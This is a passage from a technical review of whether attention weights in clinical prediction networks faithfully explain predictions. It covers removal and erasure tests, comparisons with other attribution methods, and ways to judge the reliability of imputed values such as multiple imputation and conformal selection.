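Averages over patients can hide disagreement too. Suppose one version gives systolic pressure a weight of 0.8 in men and 0.2 in women, and another does the reverse. With equal numbers of men and women, both average 0.5, yet their weights differ for every patient. This may be why Zeng and colleagues, who compared average weights, saw only modest differences between five networks of the same type.

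In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of consistency that also used combined weights. They trained networks to recognise diabetes from the Korean national health and nutrition survey of 2010 to 2017. The data have one row per person instead of a time series, so the problem is simpler than in intensive care. The team compared four designs, which had either one or 20 attention layers and either fixed weights or weights drawn from a normal distribution, much as in Heo and colleagues' network. They split the data into ten folds, combined the attention values within each fold into a representative set, and measured consistency with correlations.

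All four designs predicted diabetes very well. The two with randomly drawn weights had well-calibrated probabilities and consistent attention. In the two with fixed weights, attention was concentrated on a few variables. Kim and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared attention weights. For three variables, attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an index of 0.66, and equal weights give 0.33.

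Attention may be concentrated and inconsistent for the same reason. If two variables carry nearly the same information, a network with fixed weights can put almost all its attention on either one, and which one depends on chance in training. Random noise in the network's weights makes it risky to rely on a single variable, so the network spreads its attention and the result depends less on chance. That would make the attention weights more repeatable without making them more faithful.

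### Agreement with statistics and medical knowledge

Kim and colleagues also compared attention with conventional statistics. For each numerical variable they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the variable's averages in people with and without diabetes, divided by the standard deviation. For categorical variables they used a similar measure, Cramér's V. They checked whether the top 5% of variables by effect size were also the top 5% by attention, and fitted a regression over all variables. Agreement was poor for all four designs. They advise against relying on attention to judge which variables matter in clinical settings for now.

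The result is a good reason not to use attention weights as a substitute for effect sizes, but it is weak evidence that the weights are unfaithful, because effect sizes treat each variable alone. Waist size and body mass index could both have large effect sizes, even though a network that has one gains little from the other.

The network's design can also force a mismatch between attention weights and effect sizes. In the basic network that Kim and colleagues describe, the prediction is the sum of each input multiplied by its attention weight. Softmax weights are always positive, so a higher value of any variable can only push its own term towards diabetes. HDL cholesterol tends to be lower in people with diabetes, so it could have a substantial effect size, but training may keep its weight small unless the designers reverse its scale. The advantage of this network is that it has no later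 layers that could amplify or cancel a weighted input. Kim and colleagues consider this very important for interpretation.

Attention can also disagree with other explanation methods. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to every possible combination of the other features. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, SHAP tended to emphasise laboratory and metabolic values, whereas attention sometimes put higher weights on densely sampled vital signs. The paper attributes this to the two methods measuring different things.

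In networks that attend to individual readings, sampling frequency alone can produce such a pattern. If a record has 48 heart rates and three lactate results, and every reading gets the same weight, heart rate receives 16 times as much total attention as lactate only because a monitor recorded it every hour.

Some comparisons of attention with medical knowledge are more favourable. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023), a benchmark, plots attention over time for individual patients. Attention became more balanced across organ systems as more information arrived, then focused on the lungs again as respiratory failure became more likely. The paper describes this result as promising but in need of further study.

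*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a network that estimated the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves. The network gave slow delta waves more weight when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, which matches what is known about the brain under anaesthetics. The review warns that a high weight on one moment of the recording does not show that the moment caused the prediction.

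These patterns make the explanations plausible, and absurd patterns would have been a useful warning. But plausible patterns can arise in several ways. For example, staff usually order more blood-gas tests when a patient struggles to breathe, so attention could shift to the lungs because lung measurements become more frequent. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a network depends on the inputs it weights most.

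### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

A common intervention is to remove inputs and measure how the predicted probability changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the inputs that an explanation ranks as important. Sufficiency is the drop after removing the inputs it ranks as unimportant. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

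*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to compare six explanation methods and a random ranking. It combined the measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.80. If removing the top-ranked inputs lowers the prediction to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If removing the other inputs instead lowers it to 0.72, sufficiency is 0.08, and the score is 0.46.

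The team used MIMIC-IV data to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained three networks: StageNet, which is recurrent; a Transformer; and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an attention layer added. They explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

Their abstract recommends attention "when leveraged properly", but the method they tested, from a 2021 paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, combines each attention weight with its gradient instead of using the weight alone. It then aggregates the results across the network into one score per input.

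In the blood-pressure example, the gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the signal that the weight multiplies. In version C, systolic pressure has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 4, while mean pressure has a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.25. The products are 0.8 for systolic pressure and 0.2 for mean pressure, so gradient weighting shows that C relies on systolic pressure, which the plain weights do not show. Real networks are more complex, but the correction works on the same principle.

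The table shows how often each method had the better score. Gradient-weighted attention has six comparisons instead of nine because it does not apply to plain StageNet.

| Method | Better than random | Better than Integrated Gradients | Better than gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
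| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |

Integrated Gradients, the closest competitor, moves the inputs gradually from a reference state $x^0$ to their actual values $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ is the position on the path, not an attention weight. DeepLIFT does something similar in a single pass, and GIM adjusts the gradients to suit attention networks.

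Gradient-weighted attention clearly outperforms a random ranking, but its lead over Integrated Gradients is too small to mean much. If the two were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four times out of six about a third of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, and Fan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients was never far behind the leader.

Speed is the stronger argument for gradient-weighted attention. The team estimates that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which implies about 41 hours, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which implies less than three.

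Fan and colleagues suggest that designers could add attention layers to recurrent networks to make them easier to explain, and report that this does not harm prediction, which their results mostly support. For death, the AUPRC rose from 0.687 to 0.696, while the AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.944. For ketoacidosis, the AUPRC stayed at about 0.08, but the F1 score fell from 0.168 to 0.057. The added layer also changes the model, so its attention explains the predictions of the new model, StageAttn, and not those of the original StageNet.

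Gradient-weighted attention gave strong results except on the Transformer that predicted length of stay. Fan and colleagues blame the model's poor training, since it was right for 24% of samples, compared with about 58% for the other two networks. If they are right, this is a serious limitation, because developers most need to debug poor models, and a faithful explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one.

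They did not score plain attention weights, so their results do not support a chart of those weights. They cite Chefer and colleagues as evidence that gradient weighting greatly improves on attention scores alone. Similarly, Serrano and Smith found that in text classification, gradients often predicted the effect of erasing an attention weight better than the weight itself did.

### A model that passes the erasure test

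One clinical model has passed a test of its plain attention weights. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built a network that forecasts each variable's next measurement, such as the next lactate result. For every variable, the network keeps the latest value, the time since that value, and the slope between the last two readings. One attention layer operates on the latest values of all variables, and another operates on their slopes.

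The erasure test used PhysioNet records with 37 variables. For each forecast, it set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and measured the change in squared error. It then did the same with the three smallest. Erasing the largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), to nearly 20 times its normal value of about 0.002. Erasing the smallest weights changed the error by −0.00001.

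The effect varied a lot between the variables that the model was forecasting. These are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000:

| Forecast variable | No weights erased | Three largest erased | Three smallest erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 |
| Sodium | 1.02 | 47.92 | 1.02 |
| Lactate | 4.66 | 8.58 | 4.68 |
| Glucose | 6.41 | 10.47 | 6.41 |
| Troponin I | 63.79 | 75.94 | 64.02 |

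The error grew 131-fold for oxygen saturation and by 19% for troponin I, a sign of heart damage. For all 20 variables that Joshi and Hauskrecht list, erasing the largest weights increased the error more than erasing the smallest. This is good evidence that the large weights point to information the network uses.

Comparing the largest weights with the smallest is an easy test to pass, though. A vector with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to a weighted sum unless its norm is very large, so erasing it should have little effect. Comparing the three largest weights with three random ones, or with the three ranked highest by gradient, would be a harder test.

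Rescaling also exaggerates the damage from erasing large weights. In one of the paper's case studies, of a patient with very high lactate, the three largest weights were 0.22 for bicarbonate, 0.17 for lactate and 0.11 for respiratory rate. Removing them leaves about half of the total weight, so rescaling roughly doubles each remaining weight. Such weights probably never occurred in training, which may explain part of the extra error.

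A small weight in CVTA does not mean that the variable's own last value is unimportant, because part of the forecast bypasses the attention layers:

$$\hat{y} = x + \hat{y}_r + \hat{y}_s$$

Here $x$ is the last value of the variable, $\hat{y}_r$ is the adjustment from the attention to recent values, and $\hat{y}_s$ is the adjustment from the attention to slopes. In the lactate case, the last result was 16.96 mmol/L, and the adjustments of 4.13 and 0.24 gave a forecast of 21.33 (the next result was 22.42). If the laboratory had wrongly recorded 6.96, the forecast would have started from a value 10 mmol/L too low, even with an attention weight of zero on lactate. The erasure test changes only the attention weights, so it cannot detect this direct effect of the last value on the forecast.

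The formulas also limit what the weights can show about a patient, because the measured values do not enter the scores. CVTA computes the scores from the name of the variable it is forecasting, the elapsed times, and masks that show whether staff have ever measured each variable. Joshi and Hauskrecht explain the weight on bicarbonate by the chemistry of acid build-up in a patient with high lactate. But a patient with normal lactate would have the same weights if staff had taken the measurements at the same times. The weights may well reflect a general link between bicarbonate and lactate, but they do not depend on this patient's lactate being high.

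CVTA's weights thus depend on some of the same information as ReTAMamba's reliability gate. But CVTA passes the elapsed time through a sine function, so a variable's weight can rise or fall as its last value gets older.

### Why removal tests are hard on sparse records

Deleting a word from a text usually leaves text that still makes sense, but deleting a laboratory result creates another missing value. A clinical network may have learned to treat missing values as evidence, as the network by DeVries and colleagues did, in which case the deletion adds one piece of evidence while removing another.

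Suppose a network starts with log-odds of −2.5 and adds 1.0 if a flag marks lactate as "measured", because doctors usually order the test for sicker patients. It also adds 0.5 for every mmol/L above 2.0, the average of the recorded results. To remove a result, researchers can replace it with the average and either leave the flag at "measured" or change it to "missing".

| Lactate result | Predicted risk | After replacing the value only | After replacing the value and the flag |
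|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| 4.0 | 38% | 18% | 8% |

For the patient with a lactate of 2.0, the value itself adds nothing to the predicted risk. But removing the value and the flag together lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which a researcher could mistake for the effect of the value. An explanation that ranked this lactate last would score poorly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though it was right about the value.

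Both ways of removing a value are valid. Replacing only the number shows whether the result itself affects the network's output, while also replacing the flag that records that the test was done shows the combined effect of the result and the fact that staff did the test. A researcher who wants to know whether a network relied on a doubtful number should therefore replace the number and keep the flag.

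Larger deletions make the problem worse. They can make a very sick patient's record look like a healthier patient's, as in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, so the predicted risk may fall whichever values the researchers delete. For a low-risk patient, the same deletions might increase the network's confidence, which would make comprehensiveness negative.

Sparse records also make a random ranking too easy to beat. In the versions of the datasets that Joshi and Hauskrecht used, 84% of the possible PhysioNet entries and 98% of the possible MIMIC-IV entries were missing. If researchers laid out such a record as a full grid and removed 100 entries at random, they would remove about 16 real measurements from PhysioNet or two from MIMIC-IV. If they instead removed the top 100 entries from a ranking that merely placed measured entries above missing ones, they would remove 100 real measurements.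 This would damage the prediction far more, even if the ranking did not separate important measurements from unimportant ones. A fairer baseline would choose at random among the measured entries only.

If software has already filled a gap with the average, a removal test that replaces values with the average leaves that entry unchanged. Like LIME, the test therefore finds that the entry has no influence. Integrated Gradients has the same limitation when its reference state is the average. Its formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i^0$, which is zero for such an entry, so the attribution is exactly zero.

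Joshi and Hauskrecht erased attention weights, which leaves the record intact and so creates no new gaps. But in CVTA, each weight multiplies a vector that contains both the latest value and the mask. Erasing the weight removes both, so the test does not show which one mattered. The mask does affect the forecasts, since the error rose by 5% on PhysioNet and by 62% on a very sparse version of MIMIC-III when the team trained a version without masks in these vectors.

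Removing an input can also understate its influence. Fan and colleagues describe a problem called self-repair, in which later parts of a Transformer compensate for a disturbance, partly because softmax redistributes the lost attention to other inputs. If version A lost its systolic reading, the weight would move to mean pressure, which carries nearly the same information, and the prediction would hardly change. A removal test would then show little influence for an input that had supplied 80% of the total. GIM was designed to correct for this, but it still did worse than a random ranking in two of the nine comparisons.

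### Do other attribution methods do better?

Explanation methods that do not use attention also have problems on clinical time series. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 explanation methods, including one based on attention, to a model that predicts every five minutes whether a patient will have circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. The data come from HiRID, an intensive-care dataset with 231 features, and a seven-day stay has 2,016 time steps.

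The model, a small Transformer variant with 28,600 parameters, outperformed a standard Transformer with 1.64 million. Its AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.903 for the standard model, and its AUPRC was 0.681, compared with 0.348.

Yadav and Subbian then visually examined the explanations for two patients. For each patient, they compared two predictions made five minutes apart during an episode of circulatory failure.

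- Explanations from gradient, SHAP, occlusion and deletion methods changed a lot between the two predictions, although a patient's condition should not change much in five minutes.
- Gradient and SHAP methods put almost all the importance on the current time step and left the hours before it nearly blank.
- Some occlusion and deletion methods gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction.
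- Deleting one entry at a time would take 465,696 runs of the model per patient, and the resulting maps looked like random noise.

RETAIN, the attention method in the comparison, produced smooth maps, but its values covered a narrow range and became large mostly after the failure had begun. Yadav and Subbian point out that Choi and colleagues designed it for separate hospital visits, not for a continuous recording. RETAIN is also a separate network, so its attention can explain only its own predictions. The comparison therefore does not show how well attention would explain the small Transformer.

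The authors' preferred methods, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, learn a mask that hides some entries and keeps others while trying to preserve the prediction. These methods produced smoother maps that showed more importance in the period before the failure.

The comparison reveals practical difficulties, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness. DynaMask's search rewards smoothness, so its maps are smooth partly by design. The model might respond to abrupt changes, for example when a new lactate result arrives. It might also rely mostly on current readings, because lactate, blood pressure and drugs that raise blood pressure define circulatory failure. In either case, the maps that Yadav and Subbian criticise could be the faithful ones.

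The choice of time steps is another weakness. The task is to predict failure only when the patient is not already in it, but the compared predictions fall during failure, when the model's output has no clear meaning. Giving importance to measurements taken after a prediction is a more definite error, because the team built the model so that it cannot use future data, and changing a later reading therefore cannot change an earlier prediction.

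A learned mask can also make an explanation look more certain than it is. In *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, Yadav and Subbian criticise fixed maps for ignoring uncertainty about which features matter, and use random dropout to measure that uncertainty. Learned masks can therefore be inconsistent, as attention can, but a doctor who sees only one map cannot notice this.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from how the networks use attention. *What went wrong and when?* (2020), which introduced one of the 14 methods, notes that attention weights in recurrent models do not apply directly to individual observations. The 1,000 networks in *When Attention Fails* were recurrent. CVTA's attention layers read each variable separately, so its weights apply to identifiable inputs, apart from the route that bypasses them. Its success in the erasure test is therefore not evidence that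 an LSTM's weights are reliable, and the disagreement between LSTMs does not show that CVTA's weights are unstable. Joshi and Hauskrecht trained CVTA from five random starting points to measure its forecasting error. Comparing the attention weights of those five models would be an easy way to test whether the weights are stable.

Another part of the conflict arises because an erasure test examines one network, while a comparison of training runs covers many. Versions A and B would both pass an erasure test, because the largest weight in each supplies 80% of the total, but they differ in which pressure matters. Version C would fail, since its largest weight supplies only 20%. In a study like the one with 1,000 LSTMs, some of the disagreement could be harmless, like the difference between A and B, and some could come from misleading weights like C's.

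Gradient weighting could help separate the two. It gives A and C the same explanation because they rely on the same input, and it preserves the real difference between A and B. If researchers applied it to many retrained versions of a clinical network, the remaining disagreement would be a better estimate of how much the networks differ in which inputs they use.

Even that remaining disagreement matters when a doctor doubts an input value. Suppose staff measured the patient's systolic pressure, but the mean pressure is an old reading that the software carried forward. Version A barely depends on the old reading, while version B depends on it for 80% of its total. An error in that reading would therefore distort version B's result four times as much. Neither the predicted risk nor the model's average accuracy would reveal the difference, so the hospital would have to test the version it uses.

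## Do the weights track imputation error, and what measures reliability better?

A hospital may know which inputs its model relies on without knowing whether those inputs are right. Attention weights could help it judge this only if they tend to be larger on imputed values with smaller errors. No published study appears to have compared attention weights with imputation errors in a clinical prediction model.

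Liu and colleagues (CDNet), Tan and colleagues (DATA-GRU), and Zhu and colleagues (PRISM) each showed the weights of only one or two patients. Rosnati and Fortuin plotted one patient's weights below the uncertainty of the imputed values. None of them compared the weights with the errors of the imputed values.

Jun and colleagues compared imputation error with their uncertainty scores, and Chatzis and Papadoulas compared it with signals such as how evenly attention was spread. Neither team compared it with the attention weight on a particular imputed value.

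### Attention to a variable with more gaps

The closest experiment on the weights themselves uses electricity data. *T1* (2026) presents a network that fills gaps in time series by using attention to share information between variables. The experiment hid between 10% and 70% of one variable's values and a constant 40% of every other variable's, then recorded the attention weights from the other variables to that one.

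| Layer | Weight with 10% hidden | Weight with 70% hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.195 | 0.105 | −46% |
| Last | 0.165 | 0.155 | −6% |

The weight also depended on which values were missing. In one sample, hiding the 30% of values where the variable fluctuated most lowered the weight by 10.4%, while hiding the steadiest 30% lowered it by 7.5%. The paper concludes that the network learns to give less weight to unreliable information.

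This is good evidence that attention can learn to respond to missing data. But each weight covers a variable's whole series of 96 time steps, so it cannot distinguish good estimates from bad ones within the series, and the experiment didn't compare the weights with imputation errors. The result also may not apply to mortality models. *T1* is trained to reconstruct hidden values, so relying on a poorly known variable directly raises its loss, whereas a mortality model's loss depends on how well it predicts deaths.

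### Why better predictions do not settle the question

Researchers often judge imputed values by how well a model predicts from them, because nobody knows the true values. *DeepIFSAC* (2025) does this with American health records, judging several imputation methods by how well a classifier then recognises heart failure.

*Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can predict better from estimated readings than from the true ones, so its predictive performance can't be used to judge how close the estimates are to the truth. Huang and colleagues predicted death from arterial blood pressure alone, after deleting 30% of the readings at random. The AUROC was 0.692 when they filled the gaps with straight lines and 0.679 when they restored the true readings. They suggest that the straight lines helped the classifier by smoothing out noise.

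### A test of the weights

Researchers could test the claim directly with data they already have:

1. Hide a small share of the measured values in records that the model didn't train on. Mark them as missing, so that masks, elapsed times and uncertainty scores change as well.
2. Impute the hidden values and record the absolute error of each estimate.
3. Run the prediction model on the filled records and record the attention weight on each estimate. If the model has several layers or heads, choose beforehand which weights to use.
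4. Within each feature, compute the rank correlation between weights and errors.
5. Retrain the model from new random starting points and repeat the test.
6. Compute the same correlation for simple rivals, such as the time since the last measurement.

Suppose the researchers have hidden four glucose values. The errors are in standard deviations.

| Estimate | Error | Rank of error | Attention weight | Rank of weight | Hours since last test |
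|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 1.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 12 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each of the $n$ estimates:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = +0.8$$

If larger weights marked more reliable values, they would correlate negatively with error. The correlation is strongly positive, so a doctor who trusted high weights would trust D, the worst estimate, and distrust A, the best. Elapsed time orders the errors perfectly, with a correlation of +1. The positive sign is expected because older measurements should give worse estimates.

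Four values are far too few for a real test. A correlation of 0.8 or more occurs in four of the 24 possible orders of the weights, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. With 1,000 independent values and no true relation, the correlation would usually be within about 0.06 of zero.

A positive correlation between weights and imputation errors could be useful, because doctors could learn to distrust high weights. But the correlation would have to stay positive when the hospital retrained the model. In the diabetes networks that Kim and colleagues trained, attention from different tenths of the data had average correlations of 0.01 and 0.1 in the two designs with fixed weights, and 0.99 and 0.66 in the two designs with randomly drawn weights. If the weights hardly agree, their relation to the errors may not be stable either.

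The test has to treat each feature separately because weights also reflect relevance. In the next example, the weights rise with the errors in both features.

| Feature | Errors | Weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | +1 |
| Lactate | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | +1 |
| Both together | | | −0.54 |

Pooling the features makes a perfectly misleading signal appear to support the claim, only because heart rate has smaller errors and larger weights than lactate.

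Models such as DATA-GRU and CDNet compute their attention weights from an uncertainty score, so the most important comparison is between the weights and that score. If the score tracks imputation error more closely than the weights do, a hospital should show doctors the score. Researchers could run the same test on the spread of the weights in Heo and colleagues' uncertainty-aware attention.

### Values that nobody measured

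Testing an imputation method on hidden values has a serious weakness. Hospital staff chose to measure those values, and the method may do better or worse on the ones they chose not to measure.

Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, give a formal account of the problem. Most imputation methods learn from observed values, but their purpose is to estimate missing ones, which often belong to different kinds of patients. Under certain conditions, researchers can correct for this by giving each observed value the weight

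$$w = \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the probability, given the rest of the record, that staff would measure it. Shannon and colleagues estimate $\eta$ with a classifier and use $w$ to train imputation models. This lowered the root-mean-square error by 3% on average in their simulations.

The same formula can correct a test of imputation error. Suppose staff measure lactate in 10% of stable patients' hours and 80% of unstable patients' hours, and the method estimates lactate much more accurately in stable patients.

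| Patients | Hours measured | Hours not measured | Average error | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 100 | 900 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Unstable | 800 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Hiding the measured values and imputing them gives an average error of 0.91, because most of them come from unstable patients. The average error on the values that nobody measured is only 0.35. The average error on the hidden values, weighted by $w$, is also 0.35.

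The correction requires values to be missing at random, meaning that among patients with similar records, the measured values resemble the unmeasured ones. It also requires overlap, meaning that staff sometimes measure the value in every kind of patient for whom it can be missing. If nobody tests stable patients, no hidden value can represent them. *Evaluation of data imputation strategies in complex, deeply-phenotyped data sets* (2022), which uses data from autism research, likewise treats the error on hidden values as a suitable measure when values are missing at random.

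Reweighting doesn't help when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Huang and colleagues simulated this kind of missingness in continuous glucose recordings from 352 people and compared their own imputation network with linear interpolation. The table gives root-mean-square errors in mg/dL.

| Deleted readings | Network | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Random single readings | 2.66 | 2.91 |
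| Stretches chosen by physical activity | 10.33 | 12.34 |
| Stretches chosen because glucose was below 70 or above 150 | 23.50 | 28.94 |

Part of the increase comes from the length of the gaps. In a separate test, the network's error grew from 2.84 for 15-minute gaps to 8.23 for one-hour gaps. But the last two rows both involve long stretches, and the network's error still more than doubled when the deletions depended on glucose. If sensors tend to fail at extreme values, a test that hides single readings at random would therefore make the estimates look far more reliable than they are.

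A hospital could avoid the problem by measuring some of the missing values. For example, its laboratory could test leftover blood from a random sample of patients for whom nobody had ordered a creatinine test. Comparing the estimates with those results would show how accurate they are for the patients who need them.

### Leaving uncertain values missing

Weatherhead and Goldenberg run an imputation network with dropout 16 times and leave a value missing if the runs disagree too much, instead of relying on attention weights. Suppose four runs estimate one missing heart rate as 88, 90, 91 and 91, and another as 70, 85, 95 and 110. Both average 90, but the standard deviations are 1.2 and 14.6. If the largest standard deviation allowed were 5, the software would enter 90 for the first heart rate and leave the second blank.

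To choose thresholds, Weatherhead and Goldenberg hid known values in a validation set and computed the uncertainty of each estimate. They then set the thresholds so that 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of those estimates would pass. They tested two networks on the first 24 hours of intensive care, using three datasets:

| Dataset | Patients |
|---|---|
| eICU | 113,381 |
| MIMIC-IV | 49,523 |
| HiRID | 12,859 |

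The networks imputed six vital signs. The team hid 30% of the values in five patterns, including one that removed all six signs for a stretch of time, as happens when staff disconnect a patient for a procedure.

The error generally rose as looser thresholds let more uncertain estimates pass, for both networks and in all three datasets. In one eICU test, the mean absolute error changed by 0.3 standard deviations across the thresholds. Attention weights lack this kind of evidence, which compares the signal with the errors in estimating hidden values. However, the thresholds pool all six vital signs, so part of the trend may come from some vital signs being easier to estimate than others.

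The effect on mortality prediction was less consistent. In one eICU test, the AUPRC was highest when the software imputed only the 60% of values with the lowest network uncertainty, and lower with full imputation or none. In one HiRID test, the best share was 20%. Many other combinations showed no clear best threshold. The team measured these AUPRCs on the validation set, so choosing the best threshold from them makes the gain look larger than it would be for new patients.

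Selective imputation has also helped in protein research. *PEPerMINT* estimates the uncertainty of each imputed measurement, and discarding the most uncertain ones raised the AUC of a later analysis from 0.78 to 0.84. Without any imputation, the AUC was 0.68.

Weatherhead and Goldenberg's thresholds have no formal guarantee. A network can also be consistently wrong across runs. If a nurse gives a patient a drug that slows the heart while the monitor is disconnected, all 16 runs may agree on a heart rate of about 110 when the true rate is 80. Their results also provide little evidence about laboratory tests, because the study used the six most frequently measured variables and excluded patients with more than 12 hours of continuous missing data in any variable.

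### Multiple imputation and calibrated intervals

Multiple imputation draws several candidates for a missing value. Researchers can turn these candidates into intervals and check how often the intervals contain the true value. Well-calibrated 90% intervals contain it about 90% of the time.

*Beyond Accuracy* compares six imputation methods in this way by deleting values from five complete tables of numbers. MICE, a common form of multiple imputation that predicts each variable from the others in turn, had the best calibration overall. SoftImpute, which assumes that a few underlying factors explain most of the data, had the worst. It gives nearly the same answer on every run, so its intervals are too narrow. It was often more accurate, though. On housing data with 30% of the values deleted at random, its mean absolute error was 0.472 standard deviations, compared with 0.779 for MICE.

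The less accurate method may therefore be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to repeat a test, because its intervals better reflect the possible error. MICE assumes that values are missing at random, and the study found that accuracy and calibration generally worsened when they were not. None of the study's five tables contains hospital time series, so the methods could rank differently on intensive-care records.

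A neural network can also produce intervals. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Attention Recurrent Neural Network for Heterogeneous Time Series Imputation* (Qian, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2024) presents DEARI, an imputation network with attention layers. In its Bayesian version, some parameters have probability distributions instead of fixed values, so repeated runs give a range of estimates. With 10% of the observed values in eICU hidden, its mean absolute error was 0.160, compared with 0.170 for the best earlier network they tested. In one example, the range narrows near measured values, as it should. But Qian and colleagues don't report how often the ranges contain the hidden values, and they didn't test predictions based on the imputed data.

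### How conformal selection works

*SafeImpute* goes further by trying to limit the share of bad estimates among those it releases. It estimates missing results of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months. The imputation network links each visit to the same patient's neighbouring visits and to similar visits by other patients. Conformal selection then decides which estimates to release:

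1. **Define a bad estimate.** The team chose a maximum error $\delta$ of 0.6 percentage points of HbA1c for data from the Mayo Clinic and 1.0 for MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.
2. **Give every estimate a risk score.** The software repeatedly removes some of the links at random, weak ones more often than strong ones, and measures how much the estimate varies. It adds a penalty for visits with few links.
3. **Find known bad estimates.** The network estimates HbA1c for a calibration set of $n$ visits that have real results but were not used for training. The software picks out the estimates with errors of $\delta$ or more.
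4. **Compute a p-value for each new estimate.** This shows how low the new estimate's risk score is compared with the scores of known bad estimates:

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration estimates with a lower risk score}}{n+1}$$

5. **Choose a cut-off.** The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. The software releases those $k$ estimates. The target $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad estimates among those released.

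Suppose the calibration set has 99 visits, 40 of them with bad estimates. There are five new estimates, and $\alpha$ is 0.20.

| New estimate | Bad calibration estimates with a lower score | p-value | Limit $k\alpha/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 34 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the software releases the first three estimates and withholds the other two.

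The procedure works because a bad new estimate should rank like any other bad estimate, and therefore rarely gets a very low p-value. The probability that an estimate is bad and also has a p-value of at most 0.12 is no more than 0.12. Among five estimates, this allows for at most 0.6 bad ones on average, which is 20% of the three released. (The full proof also has to account for the cut-off depending on the data.)

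### What SafeImpute achieved

The table compares the estimates that SafeImpute released with the hidden HbA1c results. Errors are in percentage points of HbA1c.

| | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target false discovery rate | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Bad estimates among those released | 0% | 36.7% | 34.4% |
| Share of all estimates released | 11.3% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Share of good estimates released | 18.2% | 9.8% | 21.6% |
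| Mean absolute error, released estimates | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mean absolute error, all estimates (slightly different network) | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

The Mayo Clinic result looks excellent, but the dataset has only 84 patients, and the percentages match six released estimates out of 53. On MIMIC-III, the share of bad estimates was slightly above the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over many repetitions, not to each batch.

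The selection improved the MIMIC estimates only modestly. The figures imply that about 57% of all MIMIC-III estimates were good, compared with 63% of those released. For MIMIC-IV, the shares were about 55% and 66%. More than a third of the released estimates were still wrong by at least one percentage point, so a true HbA1c of 7% could be estimated as 8%.

The risk score itself did contain information about the error. When the team grouped the Mayo Clinic and MIMIC-III estimates by score, groups with higher scores had larger average errors. The score also seems to identify cases that are easier for other methods. On MIMIC-III, MICE's error was 1.18 over all the hidden results but 1.04 over those SafeImpute selected.

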